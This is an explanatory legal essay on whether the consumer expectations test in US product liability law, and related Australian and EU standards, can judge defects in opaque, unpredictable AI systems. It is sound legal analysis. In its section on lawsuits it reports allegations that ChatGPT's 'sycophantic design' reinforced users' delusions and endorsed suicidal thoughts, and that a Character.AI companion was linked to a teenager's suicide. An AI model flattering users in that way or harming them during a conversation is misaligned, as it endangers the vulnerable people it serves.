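# Does the consumer expectations test fit opaque, unpredictable AI? The scholarly debate

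## What the consumer expectations test asks

The consumer expectations test is a rule of product liability law, which governs when makers and sellers must pay for injuries their products cause. Under the test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts across the United States adopted it in the 1960s and 1970s, and many have since restricted or dropped it. Legal scholars disagree about whether it can work for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn their behaviour from data, are hard to explain and sometimes surprise even their makers. Most of the debate concerns United States law, where each state sets its own rule.

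### Carelessness and defect

Someone hurt by a product can sue in negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must then prove what a careful maker would have done differently, and the maker usually holds the evidence. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In product cases the claimant must still show that a defect in the product caused the injury, so the maker is not liable for every injury its product causes.

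*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces strict product liability to Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Traynor argued that manufacturers should be liable for dangerous products even if no one could prove carelessness, because they are better able to foresee and remove hazards. His court adopted the idea in 1963, and other states soon followed.

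Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds. A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the product's intended design, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a danger built into every unit by the design, such as an unguarded hole in a power lawn mower. A warning defect is missing or inadequate information about a danger or about safe use, such as poor instructions for fitting a telescope's sun filter. The Supreme Court of California discussed the cases behind all three examples in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978).

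Design defects are harder to identify than manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect is a mistake by the maker's own standards, as Owen (2008) points out in *Design defects*, and a court can find it by comparing the unit with the blueprint. A design claim challenges the blueprint itself, and with it the whole product line. Comparing units doesn't help when they all share the danger, so the court needs an outside standard of how safe the product should be. The same difficulty arises for a trained AI model, whose copies are normally identical.

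### Section 402A

The first such standard came from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Its Restatements set out the common law as rules that courts are free to adopt. Under Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a commercial seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" is liable for the resulting physical harm, even after taking all possible care and even to people who never bought anything from the seller. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an online casebook, the vast majority of states adopted the section.

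*Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, an InDret teaching handout, reprints the official comments that define a defect. Under comment g, a product is defective if it leaves the seller in a condition that the ultimate consumer does not contemplate and that will be unreasonably dangerous to that consumer. Under comment i, the danger must go beyond what "the ordinary consumer" who buys the product would contemplate, given what the community at large knows about it. Whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil and butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil are unreasonably dangerous, but good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes people drunk, nor is good butter merely because it harms the arteries.

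The test applies a shared standard, so neither the victim's private belief nor the engineers' inside knowledge decides whether a product is defective. The Restatement's examples of bad goods are contaminated ones. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, argue that the drafters had in mind manufacturing defects and designs that fail at their obvious job, and that courts were wrong to extend the rule to every design. Both men drafted the Restatement that replaced the one containing section 402A. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld has since offered a different reading of that section.

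### *Barker*: two routes to a design defect

In August 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site in Santa Cruz. The regular operator had called in sick because, he later testified, the day's lifts frightened him. Barker was raising lumber on sloping ground when co-workers saw the load begin to tip and shouted to him to jump. A falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The trial judge told the jurors that a product was defectively designed if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the defendants by ten votes to two.

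The Supreme Court of California reversed and gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. A claimant can show that the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or the claimant can show only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second way is California's version of the risk-utility test. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. The judges put the burden on the maker because it holds the technical evidence.

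The second route was needed because consumers' expectations can be too low as well as too high. An ordinary buyer can see that a mower has an unguarded hole, and under comment i that knowledge would protect the maker from liability. The court therefore treated consumer expectations as a "floor" on the maker's responsibility, where the Restatement had treated them as a "ceiling". It also accepted torts scholar John Wade's point that in many situations the consumer "would have no idea how safe the product could be made".

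The first route matters a good deal for AI because it often lets the claimant rely on circumstantial evidence, even when the accident makes it impossible to identify the specific fault. Nobody has to explain why the product failed if it plainly fell short of what people expect.

### *Soule*: the limits of everyday experience

Sixteen years later the same court, the Supreme Court of California, narrowed that route in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). A skidding Datsun had hit the claimant's Camaro near the left front wheel, which broke free, collapsed backwards and crumpled the floor under her feet. Both her ankles were fractured. The jury was told it could apply either *Barker* test, and it awarded her $1.65 million. General Motors argued on appeal that courts should abolish the expectations test because it defies definition and rests on unstable and often unreasonable opinions. The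 company added that consumers know little about how safe complex products can be, and that the test makes it easy for jurors to focus on one accident without weighing risks and benefits.

The judges kept the test but confined it to cases where jurors can conclude from the everyday experience of a product's users that its design violated minimum safety assumptions. Their examples were cars that explode while idling at stoplights, lose their steering on the way out of the dealership, or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. In such cases the maker may not defend the design with expert evidence about risks and benefits. The claimant may not call experts to tell jurors what to expect when the matter is within their common knowledge, though for a specialised product experts may sometimes testify about what its actual users expect. Where the test does not apply, the jury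 must weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

The consumer expectations test did not apply to Soule's accident, because ordinary drivers have no settled idea of how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision. The court still upheld her award, finding the mistaken jury instruction on the test harmless because both sides had relied on expert evidence about the design at trial.

The Supreme Court of California rejected General Motors' argument that the test excludes complex products. A car is complex, but one that explodes at a stoplight still fails the test. The test applies when users commonly hold an assumption about how the product should perform in the circumstances in which it failed.

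The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows how hard that can be to prove. Mallory Harcourt had owned a Tesla Model X for four days when she left the key fob inside and the doors open. The car had no start button. Her son, aged two and a half, climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive, pressed the accelerator and pinned her against a wall. She chose to rely only on consumer expectations, arguing that people expect a toddler to be unable to drive a car. The trial judge said the car might be defective but ended the case without a verdict, and the appeal judges agreed with his decision. They reasoned that most injuries are unexpected, and that if surprise were enough, "every product would be found to have a design defect". They also doubted that people's assumptions about ordinary cars would apply to such an unusual one. The same doubt could weaken claims over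 any novel product, including AI.

California courts have applied the test inconsistently. The California Court of Appeal noted that earlier panels had applied it to airbags because they are commonplace, while another panel refused to do so for a low-speed collision. Courts there have also refused to apply it to a rare side effect of a drug and to the behaviour of a car roof in a rollover. Clune describes a 2017 Nevada appeal about a car roof that had the opposite result. Ford argued that no consumer has expectations about a roof's strength-to-weight ratio. The Supreme Court of Nevada disagreed and held that expert evidence could help jurors decide whether the roof gave less protection than a reasonable consumer would expect. Much therefore depends on whether experts may inform an expectation or jurors must already hold it.

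### The reasonable alternative design and the count of states

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) has a separate rule for each kind of defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must prove that there was such an alternative, meaning a safer, feasible design that the maker could have used at acceptable cost. A product's failure to meet consumer expectations remains relevant but no longer establishes a defect by itself. The drafters made an exception for products that fail to perform their manifestly intended function, where a court may infer the defect from the accident.

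Twerski and Henderson acknowledge that this is negligence in substance. They kept the word out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, and they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". In 2009 they counted twenty-five states whose decisions clearly supported section 2(b). They added that in other states, too, claimants rarely reach a jury without offering an alternative design unless the product has simply malfunctioned. They were assessing a rule they had drafted, but the second claim is about what happens in litigation and does not depend on which label a state prefers.

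The usual summary is that most states have moved to risk-utility. Clune surveyed all fifty states and Washington, D.C., and sorting her findings by the role that consumer expectations play gives a more mixed picture as of 2024:

| Role of consumer expectations in design cases | Jurisdictions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sole test | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont | 7 |
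| Test for the jury, but the claimant must also prove a reasonable alternative design | Arkansas, Indiana, North Dakota, Utah, Virginia, Wyoming | 6 |
| Main test, with risk-utility evidence where jurors' everyday knowledge runs out | Connecticut, Oregon | 2 |
| One of two routes open to the claimant | Alaska, Hawaii, New York, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Washington | 7 |
| Available only where the facts are simple enough for lay jurors | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida | 4 |
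| Limited or loosely defined role | Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, New Jersey | 4 |
| None, or almost none (risk-utility or an equivalent) | The remaining 20 states and Washington, D.C. | 21 |

Thirty jurisdictions therefore keep the test in some form, but only seven use the classic 1965 version. Grouping the rows differently shows that at least thirty-three of the fifty-one steer claimants with complicated design claims towards risk-utility evidence. The usual summary fairly describes what those claimants will have to prove, but it is wrong if it means that consumer expectations have disappeared.

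States' positions also shift. Twerski and Henderson counted Wisconsin as a pure consumer expectations state, while Clune now counts it as a risk-utility state. Florida's supreme court rejected risk-utility in 2015, but an appeals court there brought it back for complex cases in 2020. The Pennsylvania courts declined to adopt the new Restatement in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014).

### Objections older than AI

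Critics had several complaints about the test long before anyone applied it to software, including one about bystanders. Comment i describes a person who buys the product, but a pedestrian hit by a car did not buy the car and may have no expectations of it. A court can ask what the driver would have expected, but then the pedestrian's protection depends on someone else's beliefs.

Claims also fail under the test when the danger is obvious. Twerski and Henderson recount a 2002 Maryland case in which a three-year-old boy found his father's handgun and magazine, loaded the gun as he had seen people do on television, and killed himself. His family proposed several designs that would have made the gun harder for a small child to fire. The court dismissed the claim because the gun had worked exactly as any consumer would expect. Under a pure expectations test, a maker can leave out a cheap safety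 device as long as everyone can see that it is missing. Full disclosure of a danger can also defeat a claim, which is why warnings matter so much under the test.

The test's focus on what buyers expect comes partly from contract law. A seller who puts goods on the market implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, and the Supreme Court of California acknowledged in *Barker* that the consumer expectations test derives from that warranty. Protecting what the buyer bargained for makes sense when the loss is a bad bargain, but it is less obviously the right aim when the loss is a crushed ankle that a few dollars would have prevented. The test can also be too strict. A valuable new drug with a side effect that nobody could have known about is more dangerous than its users expected, but few people would call it badly designed.

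Critics also object that the test is vague. In a 2016 opinion, Justice Zarella of the Connecticut Supreme Court wrote that it gave jurors too little guidance and had often served to deny recovery. Clune replies that critics are attacking the 1965 version of the test, and that jurors in states such as Nevada now hear expert evidence and reach reasoned conclusions. This is a fair answer to the vagueness objection, but it does less to resolve the test's problem with bystanders. The usual remedy for its problem with obvious dangers is to add a risk-utility test as an alternative, as California did.

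### Opacity, unpredictability and hallucination

Courts disagree on whether software is a "product". Some treat an application as a product when the complaint is about its design, while others treat it as a service or as information, which leaves the claimant to sue for negligence. A court applies the consumer expectations test only if it finds that the software is a product.

Three properties of AI systems come up repeatedly in the debate, and writers often conflate them. Opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a learned system produced a particular output. Unpredictability is the difficulty of saying in advance what the system will do in a particular case, even when its overall error rate is known. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court decision that does not exist.

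Suppose a program that reads photographs of moles gets three in every hundred wrong. Its developer can measure that rate quite precisely on test images, but the program is still unpredictable in the sense that matters here, because the developer can't say which patient's photograph it will misread next. Opacity is different from unpredictability. A program that reads clearly printed digits may be right practically every time even though nobody can say how it does it, and engineers may be able to trace an error afterwards that they could not have foreseen. Hallucination is narrower than either, since it is a kind of output that only systems that make statements can produce, so a car that brakes too late has made a different kind of error.

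Opacity mainly affects proof. It is a problem for a claimant who must identify a better design, but much less of one under *Barker*'s first test, where the failure itself can be evidence of a defect. Unpredictability affects the expectation itself. A patient who knows that the program misreads three photographs in a hundred may still expect it to read hers correctly, and neither section 402A nor the California cases settle which of those beliefs a court should use to judge the product.

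## Whether people can hold expectations of an unpredictable system

A person can know that a system is fallible and still expect it to work in a particular situation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two pedestrians and killed one of them, Naibel Benavides Leon. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarised McGee's testimony in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025). He knew that watching for stop signs was his job and that the car could not stop in all circumstances, but he thought that, with Autopilot on, it would stop for a parked car. A jury later held Tesla partly responsible.

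One driver's beliefs don't decide a case, but if ordinary drivers are as divided as McGee was, a court has no single expectation to apply. Some scholars conclude that courts should weigh risks and benefits instead. Others think people's expectations are definite enough to use, and still others would rewrite the test.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these views. A chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a drug, and she takes it and is injured. A filter that checks doses would cost $2 per user a year and prevent one such injury a year for every 100,000 users. Each injury costs $300,000.

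### Weighing risks and benefits

Australian law treats goods as defective if they are less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that this standard gives courts too little guidance when the product is AI. Users of a diagnostic program don't know how it works or what could go wrong with it, so a judge trying to identify their expectations may rely on his or her own instead. Hype may also have shaped the expectations people do have. Some buyers of automated cars, for example, expect them to be flawless.

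Nguyen doubts that people will learn what to expect from AI as it becomes familiar, because ordinary users can't follow how an opaque, probabilistic system makes decisions. This conclusion seems hasty, since people can learn how often something fails, and in what conditions, without knowing why.

His other answer is stronger. He cites research that found automated vehicles 5.25 times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely when turning. If everyone knew such figures, consumers would expect these dangers and the test would protect them less, as has long been the case with obvious dangers.

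Nguyen says many scholars of AI liability prefer the risk-utility test. He favours a narrow version, taken from Owen, in which the court judges only the change the claimant proposes rather than the whole product. The court weighs the value of preventing accidents like hers against the price of the change, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers.

In the drug-dose case, the filter saves $300,000 for every 100,000 users, or $3 each, and costs $2 each. On these figures, the chatbot is defective without it, whatever anyone expected. But the margin is only $1, and a filter that catches false doses will probably block some correct ones too. If those refusals cost the average user more than $1 a year in wasted time or delayed treatment, leaving the filter out was reasonable.

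The court therefore needs to know how often false doses injure people, how many of those injuries the filter would prevent, and how the filter would affect good answers. Most of that evidence is in the developer's logs and test results. This is less of a problem for the user in California, where the developer bears the burden of proof on risks and benefits, than in states that follow the Restatement (Third).

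### Expecting a result

People can expect a car to stop for a pedestrian without knowing anything about its vision software. Courts have reasoned this way about older products. In *Harcourt*, the California Court of Appeal identified two circumstances in which the state's supreme court has accepted that consumers hold minimum safety assumptions: extreme failures, such as a car exploding at a stoplight, and common safety devices in common situations. In a 1982 case, a sharp turn threw a bus passenger to the floor from a seat with no rail or pole within reach. She called no expert, but her testimony and photographs of the bus were enough for the case to go to a jury.

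California courts have also applied the test to products containing asbestos. Users could expect normal use not to give them a fatal lung disease, even though the fibres were invisible and few users could have explained the hazard.

The strongest practical argument for the test is that it makes a defect easier to prove. Commentary in the National Law Review points out that nobody can trace a particular answer from a language model to a specific piece of programming. A claimant can say that the developer should have trained the model differently, but she will struggle to show that the retrained model would have answered her question correctly. Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars think opacity will usually make it impractical to prove negligence or a defect. They think this justifies strict enterprise liability, under which a business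 pays for the harm its AI causes whether or not anyone proves a defect. The consumer expectations test is less drastic because it still requires a defect, but the claimant can rely on the failure itself to prove one.

According to an essay in Lawfare, Justice Traynor made a similar point about factories, arguing that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets that the public can't inspect or understand. Clune defends the consumer expectations test for products in general. She would keep risk-utility but wants consumer expectations to be part of design law everywhere, because she thinks the test meets a need that risk-utility alone cannot.

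In the drug-dose case, the price of the filter no longer matters. The user has to show that ordinary people expect a chatbot to give the right dose or decline to answer. If people do expect that, the product is defective even if the filter would have cost $10. If most people know that chatbots hallucinate and expect to check a dose elsewhere, the user's claim may fail even though a $2 filter would have paid for itself.

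A California judge would first decide whether everyday experience supports any expectation. A chatbot that recommends ten times the normal dose of a common painkiller looks like an extreme failure, but one that recommends a slightly high dose of a rare cancer drug does not, because few people know the right dose. The argument from results is therefore convincing for gross errors but much weaker for subtle ones, which may become the more common kind as chatbots improve.

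### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, is the lead drafter of an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), he argues that the institute's 1998 Restatement works badly for AI safeguards and that the 1965 version, properly understood, would work better.

His argument starts with manufacturing defects, which the Restatement (Third) treats as departures from what the maker intended. Almost all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the drafters defined malfunctions the same way. That seemed to make the consumer expectations test in section 402A unnecessary.

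The definition suits an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag meets that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has done what the maker intended and so has not malfunctioned.

Geistfeld argues that software safeguards are different because developers typically code them as goals, such as "filter harmful content" or "do not crash". The developer therefore intends the safe outcome. Whenever a filter lets harmful content through, it departs from that intent, and the Restatement (Third) treats the failure as a malfunction. The developer is strictly liable even if it built the filter carefully and could not have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax, because adding a safeguard makes the developer liable whenever the safeguard fails.

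The drug-dose case shows how the tax could work. Suppose that false doses would injure two people a year for every 100,000 users and that the filter would stop one of those injuries. Suppose also that a developer that leaves the filter out pays only for the injury it would have prevented. The developer's yearly cost per user is then:

| Rule for a false dose that gets past the filter | Without the filter | With the filter |
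|---|---|---|
| Always a malfunction | $3 in damages | $2 for the filter and $3 in damages |
| A malfunction only if the filter was more dangerous than consumers expect | $3 in damages | $2 for the filter, if consumers expect some errors |

The developer saves $2 per user by leaving out a worthwhile filter under the first rule, but saves $1 by installing it under the second.

The second rule comes from Geistfeld, who builds on historical work by the torts scholar Michael Green. He reads section 402A as creating a warranty in tort law that makes sellers liable for malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. Unlike with an ordinary contract warranty, the injured person need not have dealt with the seller or given it notice, and the seller cannot disclaim the warranty. The court must decide whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have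 received an adequate warning don't expect a safeguard to remove every risk, so a single failure does not prove a malfunction.

Twerski and Henderson read section 402A as mainly a rule for manufacturing defects, but Geistfeld thinks it was about performance from the start and therefore suits software.

The problem he identifies depends on how a court describes the developer's intent. A developer that releases a filter knowing from tests that it catches half of dangerous doses could say that it intended to sell a filter of that quality. If the court agreed, a missed dose would not depart from the developer's intent, and there would be no perfection tax. The tax is thus a prediction about how courts will read the Restatement. Under his solution, courts must also still decide how many failures consumers expect, which is difficult.

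### Judging a system by its average

Geistfeld in 2017, Gerhard Wagner in 2019 and Ruth Janal in 2020 proposed an answer to that question, which is to judge whether an AI system is defective by its average performance, so that a single failure would not be decisive. This suits a technology whose error rate is easier to know than when it will next make an error. In the case of the patient and her mole photograph, the court would consider the program's known error rate and not her hope that it would read her own picture correctly.

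The court then needs a benchmark for the average. Suppose the chatbot gets one dose question in 1,000 wrong and pharmacists get two in 1,000 wrong. The chatbot is safe enough compared with pharmacists, so the injured user loses, even though a $2 filter would have saved $3. If rival chatbots have the filter and get only one question in 2,000 wrong, the same chatbot looks defective compared with them. The choice of benchmark can decide the case, so the proposal needs a reason for that choice.

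An average can also hide the kind of error that people mind most. Medical AI systems tend to raise more false alarms than doctors but miss fewer cases of disease, so a single score is a poor measure of whether a patient is safer. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from a bright sky, and its driver died. An attentive human would probably have seen the trailer. A car could be safer than human drivers overall and still fail in a way that hardly anyone would expect. European courts have sometimes held that the public may reasonably expect more safety than a product statistically provides.

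### Nguyen's combined test

Nguyen prefers the risk-utility test for complex AI but would keep the consumer expectations test in Australia. He models his proposal on California's two tests. Courts would apply consumer expectations to simple designs, where people know what to expect, and risk-utility to complex designs and obvious dangers.

Nguyen adds a rule for AI that where clear technical or regulatory standards exist, the court would apply consumer expectations even to a complex system, because people are entitled to expect the system to meet those standards. Australian courts already reason this way. In 2018 the New South Wales Court of Appeal treated a ladder's failure to meet an Australian standard as compelling evidence of a defect. In 2021 the Full Federal Court held that people may expect a medical device with a European CE mark to comply with the rules behind the mark. Nguyen would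 go further and presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory standard, unless the maker proves otherwise. He would also judge a product's safety as of the time the maker gives up control of it, because developers keep updating AI systems after supplying them.

For the drug dose, a court would first need to know whether a clear standard covers the chatbot. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration classifies medical software by risk, but a general-purpose chatbot might fall outside that system. The court would then compare the $2 cost with the $3 saving.

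Nguyen's scheme gives courts clearer instructions than present law does. It does so by making the public's actual beliefs largely irrelevant in AI cases, since courts would decide by the standard or the cost comparison. He would probably accept that. He points out that courts often bring costs into the expectations test anyway, and that in 1975 the Supreme Court of Washington listed a product's cost, the gravity of the possible harm and the feasibility of reducing the risk among the factors that determine what consumers may expect.

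### The European directive

The European Union kept expectations as its standard when it replaced its 1985 product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. As in Australia, a court can find that people are entitled to expect a level of safety even if the public has never thought about it. This avoids much of the objection that people have no definite expectations of AI, but the judge must use something other than the public's actual expectations to decide what people are entitled to expect.

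The directive lists circumstances for judges to consider, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Nguyen finds this factor ambiguous because a court could use it to require developers to make continued learning safe, or could decide that users should expect a learning product to change. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to fulfil that purpose. This comes close to the rule that worries Geistfeld, although in Europe the failure is only one circumstance among several.

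The text does not settle whether judges may weigh costs against benefits. In a 2009 case about airbags that inflated wrongly, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that such weighing is part of the European standard for design defects. A German court might therefore use the same $2 and $3 figures as an American one.

The directive does more to change how claimants prove a defect. A court must presume one in any of these situations:

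- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm;
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. The user who received the false dose could ask for the chatbot's error logs, and if the developer withheld them despite a court order, the court would presume a defect. The developer might still argue that her complaint is really about information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product.

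Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so national laws based on the 1985 directive will still govern claims over older products. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, but states may remove this defence for certain kinds of product, so national rules on it may continue to differ.

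### What courts have decided so far

American courts have said more about whether a chatbot is a product than about whether one is defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a character on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions" within it. According to Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability in the U.S*, the alleged defects included missing age checks, a lack of effective tools to exclude indecent content and deliberately human-like behaviour.

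The ruling decided only whether Garcia's allegations could support a claim. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The court therefore never decided whether the app was defective under the consumer expectations test or any other test.

Commentators disagree about Judge Conway's distinction. Bexis (2025), on the Drug and Device Law blog, takes the case to mean that a chatbot's outputs cannot support a product claim. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects the distinction as illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The judge herself connected the two, writing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape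 Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). If a chatbot gave a user the wrong dose, the user would therefore do better to sue over the missing filter than over the answer.

If *Garcia* had continued, the parties would probably have contested which test applied. The Florida Supreme Court favoured the consumer expectations test in 2015, in a case about asbestos. A state appeals court later departed from that decision in a medical device case, reasoning, according to LexBlog, that asbestos "is not a complex product". In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, avoided choosing a test in another medical device case by finding that the claim failed under either one.

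Later chatbot cases have not settled the question. When Mondaq reviewed the litigation, the California court in *Raine v. OpenAI* had not ruled on duty, defect or causation, and no court had adopted a general theory of what makes generative AI defective. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped lawsuits from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the claimants allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that they blame its "sycophantic design" and OpenAI's inadequate safety testing.

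The closest real parallel to the drug-dose case is also from California. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If a California court applies the state's design-defect law to his case, the judge will have to decide whether people know from everyday experience how safe a chatbot's medical advice should be.

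## Proposals to judge the AI's conduct or drop the defect requirement

Some scholars propose liability rules that don't depend on what consumers expect. One would ask whether the machine's conduct would have been careless if a person had done the same thing. Another, strict enterprise liability, requires no proof of a defect.

### Treating the machine like a worker

A tortfeasor is someone who commits a civil wrong such as negligence. The law professor Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, uses the term "computer tortfeasor" for an autonomous machine that does a task a person could do and causes harm in doing it. He explains the idea with three accidents:

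- A crane operator picks the wrong spot to set down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by.
- A crane tips over in normal use and lands on a passer-by.
- An unmanned crane, run by a computer, picks the wrong spot and drops a steel frame on a passer-by.

The human operator is liable for negligence. The maker of the crane that tips over is strictly liable for a defective product, even if the maker was careful. According to Abbott, the law now treats the unmanned crane like the crane that tips over. He thinks the unmanned crane has more in common with the human operator, because it made the same mistake in the same job.

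He would therefore judge the unmanned crane in negligence only if its supplier proves that the machine is safer on average than a person, and would otherwise keep strict liability. In negligence, the court would ask whether the machine's act was careless, regardless of how well the engineers designed the software. The supplier would still pay any damages, since a computer owns nothing and can't be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. A faulty engine in a self-driving taxi would remain an ordinary product, because no person could do the engine's job.

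The claimant can challenge the supplier's safety figures. If a carmaker predicts one death per 200 million miles and the claimant shows that its cars cause one per 50 million, strict liability applies again.

Abbott's proposal uses a product's average performance only to choose the rule, and then judges the individual act. Tesla might have proved that Autopilot was safer than people overall and still been liable for the 2016 crash into the white trailer, if a careful driver would have avoided the crash.

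In the drug-dose case, suppose again that the chatbot makes half as many mistakes as pharmacists. Its developer qualifies for the negligence rule, but the injured user probably wins, because a careful pharmacist would not have given her that dose. She doesn't have to prove that a $2 filter was worthwhile or establish what people expect of chatbots. However, this result assumes a pharmacist is the right comparison. A general-purpose chatbot has no single human counterpart, unlike a machine that replaces a driver, crane operator or radiologist.

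### Why lighten the supplier's liability?

Abbott argues that strict liability makes a machine more expensive than a person doing the same job, which discourages automation even where it would save lives. He imagines two vehicles that each travel ten billion miles, one driven by a person who causes one death per 100 million miles and the other by a computer that causes one per billion.

| Drivers of the two vehicles | Deaths |
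|---|---|
| One human and one computer | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| One human and a computer made ten times safer | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| Two of the original computers | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Replacing the human saves ninety lives, compared with nine from improving the computer. He concludes that once machines are safer than people, getting more of them into use justifies weakening the incentive to perfect them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument holds only if the lighter rule leads people to switch. Suppose the rule made developers careless enough to double the computer's death rate. If the human switched, two computers would cause 40 deaths, still far fewer than 110, but if the human kept driving, the total would rise to 120. Abbott expects consumer demand and low costs to bring automation anyway, which weakens the case for encouraging it through liability law.

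He does not use unpredictability to separate autonomous machines from ordinary products, although other writers have. He points out that it makes no difference to someone run over by a self-driving car whether the software followed fixed rules or learned its behaviour. Courts would also struggle to tell the two kinds of software apart. Judging the AI's conduct has an advantage over the consumer expectations test, since jurors have a fair idea of how a careful driver behaves even if they don't know what to expect of a neural network.

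### When the computer becomes the standard

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a driver travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if a reasonable human driver could not have stopped in time.

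This would make people almost strictly liable for their accidents. He defends it by pointing out that courts already hold drivers with slow reflexes or poor eyesight to the ordinary standard. The claimant would have to prove that automation was practicable, so nobody would be liable for failing to buy a million-dollar car.

Courts would eventually hold machines to the same standard. A court might compare the stopping distance of a self-driving Audi with that of a self-driving Volvo. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, average or safest technology. The test would then resemble the search for a reasonable alternative design, with the Volvo as the alternative. It would also be much less simple, because jurors could no longer rely on what they know about careful people.

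### How strict is the present law?

Abbott doesn't discuss the consumer expectations test. He treats makers' strict liability for defective products as a general rule, without examining how courts decide whether a design is defective. But most claims over AI will allege a design defect, and most states favour the risk-utility test for complicated design claims, which is already close to negligence. The rules for people and machines therefore differ less than he assumes.

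In those states his proposal could even help claimants. Someone hit by a self-driving car would need to show only that a careful driver would have braked, instead of paying experts to identify better software. A supplier would then have little reason to prove that its machine was safer than a person, since doing so would make the claim against it easier to win. The premise of strict liability fits better where claimants can rely on consumer expectations alone, or where, as Geistfeld fears, courts treat every failure of a safeguard as a malfunction.

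Applying the same rule to people and machines may not lead to equal liability either. In a survey experiment on self-driving cars, accident victims were significantly more likely to sue an algorithmic driver than a human one, even though negligence applied to both. If real victims behave this way, automated cars will be more expensive to own, and fewer people may switch to them. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller difference for decisions about employment and unemployment, with respondents only slightly more likely to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than a human's.

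However, Awad and Levine (2018) found that people blame the machine less when it shares control of a car with a human and both make errors. They warn that juries may be too lenient towards partly automated cars. Such surveys also leave out lawyers, who often turn down claims that look expensive to prove.

### The human choices behind the act

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to calling AI autonomous and unpredictable, because these words suggest that people have lost control of the risks. A model's output depends on its data, its mathematical objective, its engineering and the setting in which people use it. Kim therefore prefers to call the harm "AI-mediated" and thinks the main difficulty is that many people contribute to it.

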